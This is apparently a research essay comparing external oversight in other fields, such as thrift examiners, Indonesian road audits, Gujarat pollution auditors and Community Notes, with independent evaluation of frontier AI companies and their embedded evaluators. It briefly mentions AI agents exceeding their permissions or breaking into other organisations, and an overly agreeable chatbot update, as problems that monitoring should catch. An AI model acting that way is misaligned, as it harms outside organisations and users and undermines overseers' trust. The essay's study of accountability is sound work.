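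The study's main weakness is that it doesn't measure monitoring directly. Analysts also bring a company to investors' attention, so losing one can make it harder for the company to raise money, which may itself change how managers behave. But that would not obviously explain why chief executives were paid more.

### The examiners who stayed behind

The last case concerns inspectors with legal powers. Thrifts are American savings banks that mainly lend for housing. In 1983 the office that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move did not change the rules, but most of the supervisory staff stayed in Arkansas and had to be replaced. For a time, the region's thrifts were examined less often and by less experienced people.

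John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared thrifts that had lost their examiners with other thrifts in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). Those that had lost their examiners took more risks and grew faster, and more of them later failed.

The 1986 collapse in oil prices complicates the Texas experiment. It brought down much of the local property market, which would have ruined many thrifts under any supervisor. The failures are therefore weaker evidence of the move's effect than the rapid growth and risky lending that began before the collapse. One advantage of the experiment is that the office did not move in response to those risks.

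Nobody else stepped in to restrain the thrifts. Depositors had little reason to, because federal insurance protected most of their savings. Outsiders could not demand to see a thrift's loan files. Hiring and training new examiners took time, and meanwhile the thrifts could make loans that would take years to go bad.

### Would it be the same for AI companies?

None of these departures required anyone to be caught doing wrong. Arthur Andersen's collapse was different, because the scandal drew extra scrutiny to its other clients. AI Lab Watch ended quietly, as most of the newspapers did, and a departure that nobody notices is unlikely to bring in replacements.

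The newspaper studies apply only loosely to frontier AI companies. A factory in a small town may have only one reporter who would write about it, while journalists around the world cover OpenAI and Anthropic every day. Judging by the analyst evidence, losing one watcher should have little effect on companies covered this heavily.

But a company can be heavily covered while some of its work goes unexamined. Hundreds of journalists may report the launch of a new model without one of them checking whether its biology tests support the company's conclusion. If Stein-Perlman was right that almost nobody else analysed those tests in early 2025, then on that subject OpenAI was like a company with one analyst, despite its fame. It is more useful to count the competent people watching each task, and for some tasks there are still very few.

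The thrift study is more relevant to evaluators inside the companies. Six METR employees at Anthropic have knowledge and access that nobody could replace in a week. If they left, journalists would still write about Anthropic but could not read its internal records. The comparison is imperfect because thrift examiners could order changes and METR can't. Anthropic might therefore behave the same without the METR employees, but the public would lose information about what the company was doing.

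Competition may also work differently in AI. Analysts mattered less where companies had strong competitors, perhaps because a badly run company there loses customers anyway. AI developers compete fiercely, but competition also rewards them for releasing models early, and customers rarely see the risks that a rushed safety test missed. Competition may therefore discourage waste without making developers more careful about catastrophic risks.

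### An experiment with public criticism

Before another tracker closes, funders could run an experiment to find out whether public tracking changes what AI companies do. It could cover nine companies and four subjects on which they publish test results, such as biology, hacking, automated research and loss of control. Experts would review all 36 combinations in the same way, but publish only 18 of the reviews, chosen at random, and keep the rest private until the experiment ended.

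A year later, graders who did not know which reviews had been published would score the companies' new reports on whether they explained their conclusions. If reports improved more where the criticism had been public, then public criticism works and losing it does harm. The graders would also record whether anyone else had criticised the other 18, to show whether other watchers do the same work unprompted.

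The result might understate the effect, because a company embarrassed about its biology tests may improve its hacking tests as well. With thirty-six combinations at nine companies, the experiment could also detect only a fairly large difference. If a review uncovered an urgent danger, the experts would have to disclose it immediately, whatever the experiment required.

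## Do citizens and crowds catch and correct wrongdoing?

Other people did not make up for the loss when local newspapers closed, or when bank examiners stayed behind in Arkansas. Citizens might do better with help, such as an invitation to watch, information about what to look for and an easy way to complain. Researchers have tested this on village roads in Indonesia, clinics in Uganda and factories in China. Volunteers have also checked social media posts and the expenses of British politicians, though nobody designed those projects as experiments.

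### Village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, each of 608 villages on Java was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded the work, and a typical grant of about $8,800 was more than a village government usually spent in a year. Villagers elected a small team to buy the materials and hire the workers. A dishonest team could claim for rocks it had never bought or wages it had never paid.

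In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken randomly varied how closely the villages were watched. In some villages, his staff announced before construction began that government auditors would definitely inspect the project and read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

Separately, Olken tried to get more villagers to the meetings where the team had to account for the money. Anyone could attend, but Javanese villagers think it rude to turn up without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. In two-thirds of the villages, Olken's staff sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. Half of those villages also received anonymous comment forms, and staff read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

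To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in every finished road. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel and worked out how much the whole road contained. Other staff asked suppliers and buyers about prices, and workers about their pay. Even honest projects lose some material, for example when sand blows off a truck, so Olken built four short test roads from known quantities to measure the normal loss.

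He then subtracted the log of the estimated cost from the log of the village's reported spending. If a village reported $8,000 and the engineers estimated $6,300, the result would be ln(8,000 ÷ 6,300) ≈ 0.24, or roughly 24% missing, which was about the average.

| Measure | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated reduction | Chance of a gap this large if the measure did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
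| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | 8.5 points | 6% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 56% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | 2.2 points | 46% |

The audits therefore worked much better than the invitations. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, the audits' effect was 9.1 points and the statistical evidence was stronger. One estimate for roads alone was only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance.

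### Why the audits did better

The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only after the engineers had measured the road. Many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, but the auditors' scores broadly agreed with those of Olken's engineers.

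The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages. Most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and hardly any would have supported a prosecution. This may be why almost a fifth of the money still went missing. Officials had more to fear from their neighbours than from prosecution. The audits reduced theft most where the village head faced an election within two years, and voters could punish the head for what the auditors found.

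In audited villages, relatives of the project head were also 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors did not check who was hired. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, but says the project heads may have been honestly trying to hire reliable workers.

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, and villagers were more likely to discuss corruption. But only 3% of meetings led to a serious step such as replacing an official or demanding money back. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points, while invitations alone did not raise it.

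The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, even though materials made up a much larger part of the budget. Olken doubts that this was because wages were easier to check, since villagers' suspicions of corruption were correlated with overpricing of materials but not with missing wages. He thinks villagers had a greater personal interest in the wages. A common trick was to persuade people to work on the road for nothing and then bill the project for their wages, and a worker who discovered this at a meeting could demand the money.

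Nobody had as much to gain from challenging the theft of materials. Olken assumes that each dollar of stolen materials costs a village $3.41 in lost use of the road. Stealing $500 worth would cost the village about $1,705, or 68 cents for each of its 2,500 or so adults. Few people would confront the village head over 68 cents, even though the village would benefit if someone did. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because everyone would like somebody else to do the work.

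Local officials could also weaken the comment forms. The forms had no measurable effect on theft when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools sent them home with pupils, nearly as much as with an audit, although some versions of this estimate were not statistically significant. Replies were more favourable where neighbourhood heads had chosen who received a form, even though more money was missing there.

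The averages may understate how effective citizens can be. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in those with one. They argue that credible official monitoring discourages people from watching for themselves. If participation cut missing spending by an average of 3 points across all 608 villages but had no effect in the 283 where an audit was certain, the cut in the other 325 must have averaged about 5.6 points. That is less than the audits achieved, but would be useful where no auditor is available.

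On Olken's assumptions, auditing every village was also worth the money. An audit cost about $335, and he estimated a net benefit of about $245 per village after counting the villagers' time, the cost of raising taxes and the officials' lost income.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

A famous experiment in Uganda gave citizens a much bigger role. *Power to the People* (2009), by Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson, describes the results at 50 rural clinics. In half of the communities, organisers presented a report card on the local clinic and held meetings where villagers and health workers agreed on improvements. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in those communities than in the others. *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, a VoxDev article by researchers who later repeated the experiment, reports that staff were also absent less often, more people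 used the clinics, and the benefits were still there after four years.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports the results of the later trial, which copied the original as closely as possible. The trial covered 376 health centres in 16 districts, half of which received only part of the programme. The main comparison is between the 187 centres that received either all of it or none. The researchers surveyed 7,288 households near those centres, most of them three times.

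Organisers met villagers and clinic staff separately, then brought them together to sign a "social contract" with specific promises, and returned every six months to check on progress. Twenty months after the first meetings, villagers were not monitoring their clinics more than before or visiting them more often, and child deaths had not fallen. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small increase in monitoring.

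Patients did get slightly better care and were a little more satisfied with it. Shortages of important medicines, for example, became 5.9 percentage points less common. Since citizens had not applied more pressure, Raffler and colleagues think the programme influenced health workers directly, perhaps because they felt watched or learned that their clinic was doing worse than others.

### Why the second trial failed

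Fewer than a fifth of households in the participating villages had heard of the meetings by the first follow-up survey. Raffler and colleagues still doubt that the programme reached too few people, because about 100 people came to an average community meeting. The original trial also involved only a small share of the population, with about 150 people at meetings in areas of around 2,500 households.

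They put more weight on how far Uganda's health had improved in the ten years between the trials. They compare six trials of similar programmes:

| Place and starting year | Deaths under age five per 1,000 births at the start | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
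| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |

(On Uttar Pradesh, Raffler and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting an effect on child deaths in their introduction but none in their comparison of the trials.)

The programmes helped most where the most children were dying, and they seem to have worked mainly by getting sick people to go to a clinic. Only the original Ugandan trial found that citizens had put more pressure on staff. Six trials in five countries can't prove that starting conditions explain the different results, but the 2014 trial offers some support, because child deaths did fall around the health centres where they had been most common.

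Villagers also had little power over health workers. They couldn't dismiss them or cut their pay, and staff could plausibly blame the government for missing drugs and colleagues. Care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials had attended the meetings. Officials can discipline health workers, so staff may have been responding to them instead of to the villagers. However, the officials chose which meetings to attend, and they may have picked places that were already more likely to improve.

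The original researchers' later work suggests another explanation. In 2017, Björkman Nyqvist (formerly Björkman), Svensson and Damien de Walque published results from a cheaper version of the programme, which held meetings but gave villagers no information about staff performance. It improved neither care nor health. The researchers argued that villagers who know how staff behave can challenge them about things the clinic can change, while uninformed villagers ask for things only the government can provide. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* lists 75 clinics for the whole project, 25 more than in the original trial.

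The 2014 trial provided information, including comparisons with the district average, but much of it concerned patients' knowledge, their use of the clinic and their opinions of it. Someone who learned that few people used the local clinic would not know whether the staff were lazy or the government had sent no medicine. This could explain part of the difference between the trials. Conditions in the country had also changed, so comparing the two trials cannot show which explanation is right.

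### Polluting factories in China

Citizens had a better opportunity to catch wrongdoing by Chinese factories. Large polluters have monitoring devices in their chimneys and waste pipes, and the authorities publish the readings, so anyone can see when a factory breaks the limits. But governments often fail to enforce their own standards (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*).

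The researchers recruited volunteers to complain when a factory's published readings showed a violation. They randomly assigned each factory to receive private complaints, public complaints or, in the control group, none. Volunteers made private complaints to the regulator or the company. To complain publicly, they posted the violation on the social media site Weibo and tagged the local regulator.

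Buntaine and colleagues found that the public complaints reduced violations by about 60% and also substantially reduced emissions. Private complaints to regulators had much less effect on either, and SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* describes that effect as marginal.

The complaints had similar content, so the main difference was who could see them. The researchers tested the effect of visibility by adding likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts. SCCEI reports that this made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to inspect the factory. For example, a regulator that would normally inspect after 20 out of 100 complaints would now inspect after 33.

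Local regulators in China have to protect economic growth as well as the environment, so they have a reason to be lenient with large employers. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints made regulators worry less about growth and more about unrest over pollution. Ignoring a private complaint carries no such risk, because only the person who complained knows that the regulator ignored it.

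Regulators have limited time, so they might have neglected other factories, which could then have polluted more. To check, the researchers varied by area the share of factories that received complaints. They found no sign that higher pollution from the control factories offset the reductions elsewhere.

Unlike the Ugandan villagers, the volunteers had official readings that showed which factory had broken which limit, so a company could not easily blame someone else. They could also rely on a regulator with the power to inspect and punish. 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* stresses that the complaints went through government-approved channels and worked by improving enforcement.

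The success may not carry over to other countries or problems. The researchers recruited and instructed the volunteers, which removed the free-rider problem. In a country where officials don't fear unrest, a post with many likes might have less effect. The volunteers would also have missed any factory that had tampered with its monitor.

### How Community Notes counts votes

Community Notes, on the social media site X (formerly Twitter), depends much more on the judgement of volunteers. They write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple vote would let the larger political camp attach its opinions to its opponents' posts. To prevent this, the system selects notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful.

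Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the project's original title. It scores a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and then predicts every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

- *μ* is the overall mean rating.
- *i*(rater) shows how generous this rater is in general.
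- *i*(note) shows how helpful people find this note once the formula has allowed for their viewpoints.
- *f*(rater) and *f*(note) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If they are on the same side, the product is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without being given the raters' beliefs. People who tend to like the same notes end up close together on the scale, which in practice often resembles the political left and right.

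Suppose the mean is 0.3, every rater is equally generous, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. One note pleases only the first group, while the other pleases both:

| | Partisan note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the +1 group | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the −1 group | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*(note) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, *i*(note) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
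| Simple average if 90 of 100 raters are in the +1 group | 0.82 | 0.80 |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the second. For the shared note, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for both. A simple average would rank the partisan note slightly higher because the first group is larger. But X basically requires a helpfulness of at least 0.4, so only the shared note would appear. The real calculation also penalises large values, more heavily for *i*(note) than for the viewpoints. As a result, a note's helpfulness score stays low when a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked it.

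This makes it harder for one side to take over the system, but it also blocks many notes. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas calculated in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. An accurate note on a divisive subject may remain unpublished because one side doesn't want to accept it.

The notes that do appear often come late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 46%. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

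The formula also can't detect a mistake that both sides make. If neither has seen the relevant evidence, they may agree on a wrong note. The formula can correct for political bias among people who read an AI company's risk report, but it can't reveal what the company left out.

### When Meta dropped its fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The US fact-checking programme ended in April. Meta used X's published algorithm as the starting point for its own.

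Before the change, Meta paid outside organisations to check posts, and it showed a post to fewer people if those organisations rated it false. The new notes add information but don't reduce a post's reach, so a false post could now spread further even if volunteers were as accurate as the professionals.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) examines how much the volunteers who write notes on X depend on professionals. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues used language models to classify the subjects and sources of a large number of notes. The notes cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Notes that corrected a claim from a broader false story, such as a conspiracy theory, were twice as likely as others to cite fact-checkers.

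Some volunteers who cite a fact-checker would otherwise have found another source, so a citation doesn't prove that the volunteer needed the fact-checker. But disproving a conspiracy theory may mean telephoning witnesses or tracing an old photograph, which few people do unpaid. Volunteers can spread the results to many more posts than fact-checkers could reach. But if fact-checkers lose much of their income because of Meta's decision, the notes on both companies' platforms may get worse. An evaluation of the replacement's first months would miss this, because volunteers could still cite years of earlier professional work.

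### The expenses of British MPs

The same division of labour appeared in 2009, when British newspapers investigated the expense claims of members of Parliament (MPs). Journalists including Heather Brooke had spent years requesting the records under freedom of information law. Parliament resisted, lost in court and began preparing an edited version for publication. Before it was ready, someone leaked the full files to The Daily Telegraph, which started publishing stories on 8 May.

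Parliament released its own version on 18 June. The Guardian, which did not have the leaked copy, put about 460,000 pages online and asked readers to review them. Readers could label the type of document on each page and say whether it deserved a closer look. In the first 80 hours, more than 20,000 people reviewed about 170,000 pages, far more than a newsroom could have read in that time.

But the Guardian's readers hadn't discovered the scandal, which was already six weeks old. The Speaker of the House of Commons had announced his resignation in May, and several MPs had said they would not stand again. The readers did find some further claims worth investigating.

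The Guardian's volunteers also had worse evidence than the Telegraph's reporters. Parliament had blacked out addresses in the documents the volunteers received, so they could not detect one of the most serious abuses however many pages they read. MPs could claim for a second home, and some had changed which home they called their second in order to claim for both. The Telegraph's reporters could trace these changes because they could see the addresses.

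The reporters still relied partly on public anger to get results, just as the auditors in Java relied on voters. After an official review, MPs were told to repay more than £1 million, Parliament handed control of expenses to an independent body, and courts sent several politicians to prison.

### Which AI problems suit a crowd?

Crowds did well when they could see the wrongdoing for themselves, or could rely on evidence that the wrongdoer did not control. They also needed a reason to make the effort and someone able to act on their complaints. AI companies meet these conditions for some problems but not for others:

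| Problem | Can the public see it? | Who has a personal reason to complain? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice | Yes, if the user recognises the danger | The user and their family | The developer, or a court if the user sues |
| A developer does not publish a safety document the law requires | Yes | Hardly anyone | The state, where the law provides for a penalty |
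| A published test does not support the company's conclusion | Only people with the expertise | Hardly anyone | Mainly the developer |
| An AI agent breaks into another organisation | Only if the victim notices or the developer admits it | The victim | The developer, prosecutors or regulators |
| A model used only inside the company has a dangerous ability | No | Nobody, until it causes harm | Mainly the developer |

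The overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the problem most like the missing wages in Java. It was well suited to a crowd because users could see the fault in their own conversations. OpenAI responded differently to the complaints on Twitter than to the less visible reports of delusions on Reddit. This resembles the gap between how public and private complaints were handled in China, although the delusions may also have been harder to fix.

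Anyone can find missing safety documents by comparing a company's website with its legal duties, but nobody loses a day's wages when one isn't published. Because a catastrophe could harm everyone, the benefit of preventing one is shared by even more people than the benefit of a better village road, so each person has less incentive to check. This is a reason to pay a few people to do it, as donors do when they fund scorecards. Volunteers could then bring the findings to regulators' attention.

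Larger crowds don't help detect dangerous abilities in internal models. The public sees less than the Guardian's readers, who had the pages with the addresses blacked out. One employee or embedded evaluator who can read the original records might help the public more than another thousand people reading the company's summary.

### Making AI companies easier to watch

Lawmakers could make crowds more useful by requiring developers to publish data similar to China's pollution readings. Every month, in a standard format, developers would report how many times their agents had exceeded their permissions, how many outside organisations had been affected and how long each investigation had taken. These figures would reveal little about how a model works, but journalists and volunteers could use them to ask why one company's incidents had doubled or why another had reported none.

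A company might report no incidents because it had not looked for any, so its figures would need checking in the same way as a factory's monitor. Inspectors could compare a sample of the figures with the company's original logs. The public would also have to avoid punishing a company just for reporting more incidents, since that would reward companies with the weakest monitoring.

Complaints about AI models could be more public too. Many people who find a flaw report it privately to the developer, which is safer if criminals could exploit the details. But the developer can then ignore the report without the public knowing. An independent register could publish the date of each report, the company's name, the general type of flaw and whether the company had fixed it, while keeping the method secret. That would put some of the pressure of a Weibo post on the company.

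The register should not belong to the companies, since comment forms in Java worked only when they bypassed the local officials.

Regulators would still need to respond. A well-documented public complaint could lead to action in Europe, where the Commission can investigate and fine developers. In places without such a regulator, a complaint can work only if the company cares about its reputation or a court steps in.

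If more governments make outside audits compulsory, volunteers may also decide that they no longer need to watch, as Gonzalez and colleagues believe villagers did in Java. That would matter little for internal records, which volunteers can't read anyway, but more for problems that appear only when millions of people use a product, because a team of auditors could easily miss them. Auditors could reduce the risk by publishing a list of what they had not examined, so users would know where their reports were still needed.

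## Can a watcher chosen or paid by the company stay independent?

Volunteers who leave a problem to the auditors trust them to report it. That trust may be misplaced if the auditors need the company's goodwill. An auditor is "captured" when it comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. A captured auditor can be worse than none, because a clean report may persuade regulators, customers and volunteers to stop looking.

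Frontier AI companies choose their own evaluators and pay some of them. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects what the evaluators report, but economists have measured the effect of a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke. Auditors and factory owners told researchers that an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements.

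Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, from a central fund.
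- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean, but the repeat measurements found only 19% there.

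The pattern was similar for the other pollutants. These approximate figures combine all of them:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The table shows that a pass under the old system was weak evidence that a reading was really within the limit. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, 56 ÷ 85 = 66% of passes were genuine under the old system, compared with more than 90% under the new one. The 66% is not much higher than the 56% someone could have assumed without any audit. A failing report was believable under either system, because an auditor had little reason to invent a violation.

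Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the reform did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

Actual pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they argue that those readings were genuine.

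The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The regulator did use such penalties, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

### Why more inspections did less

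The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also think the changes depended on one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if no one repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors weren't assigned at random.

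Rotation alone had not solved the problem. The old rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a factory that has to change auditors can replace one lenient firm with another.

In a second experiment with the same regulator, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists increased visits by government inspectors, whom no factory had chosen or paid. Factories in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to catch extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

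The researchers attribute the small effect to how the plants were chosen. Inspectors normally visit the factories they suspect most, but the programme assigned the extra visits at random, so fewer of them reached the worst offenders. Even where a lottery is a good way to choose inspectors, it can therefore be a poor way to choose the sites they inspect. Doubling the number of evaluators at an AI company might achieve just as little if the extra people examined its safest work, or if nobody could penalise the company for what they found.

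### Bonds, aircraft and banks

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's used to charge investors for its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the change, but that the difference disappeared afterwards.

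Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for issuers that were likely to pay high fees or had weaker credit. It might have been too strict before, but better methods would not obviously have favoured those issuers. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

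In aviation, some of the watchers work for the company they check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint employees to check designs on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House of Representatives committee investigated how the aircraft had won approval. Its 2020 report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. The report also describes cases in which such employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA.

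Independent officials can also fail if the company controls what they know. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the flight-control software involved in both crashes, so Boeing's own checkers were not the only cause.

The third case tests Anthropic's comparison between embedded evaluators and resident bank examiners. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Many of the staff he interviewed described a culture of deference to their superiors and to the banks. One recalled seeing "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

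No bank had chosen or paid these examiners. But they worked alongside bank employees every day and depended on them for information, and some came to see things from the bank's point of view. Interviews held after a disaster may exaggerate such problems, and Beim had no comparison group. Still, the interviews are evidence about the arrangement Anthropic wants to imitate, and they suggest that changing who pays would not be enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the parallel is imperfect.

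### The dispute over editorial control

In 2025, OpenAI mostly decided whether the public learned what outside testers had found at the company. OpenAI said it reported such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the proposals included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another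 at the same time.

Both proposals would protect secrets but reduce independence. Employees may speak less freely with a colleague listening. An evaluator who can work for only one company also has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Because the two people spoke anonymously, outsiders can't check whose account of the early talks is right.

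By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one person familiar with the talks. A week later it announced that METR could publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic still withholds the models' architecture because METR may work for competitors. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details when an assessment requires them. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

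OpenAI's November agreements are more restrictive. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

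The rules on talking to employees may matter more than the rules on redaction. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Evaluators also have no access to Slack, where employees message one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees are the people who can point out an evaluator's blind spots.

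OpenAI answers that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee who wants to complain about a manager is unlikely to use a procedure that begins by notifying the company, especially after the dismissals in October. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so there are no findings on that question for OpenAI to redact.

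### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a business partner. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture and Anthropic were already working together to sell AI. In December 2025 they had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings* describes the group's purpose as moving customers from AI trials to full-scale use and developing products for regulated industries. Anthropic lists financial services, health care and government among those markets.

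On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, and that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings and "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies. The researchers also asked for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed, according to Reuters.

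Tom's Guide points out that Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the rule on other business. Anthropic's criteria also say that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably survive without Anthropic's fees. The bigger problem is that it sells services built on Claude, so it could lose customers if it reported that Claude was unsafe.

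Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients, but no comparable law covers AI evaluators.

Accenture has some advantages. It can recruit more people than a small non-profit, and it knows how businesses use AI in practice. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, but readers will have more reason to doubt its reassuring reports than its critical ones.

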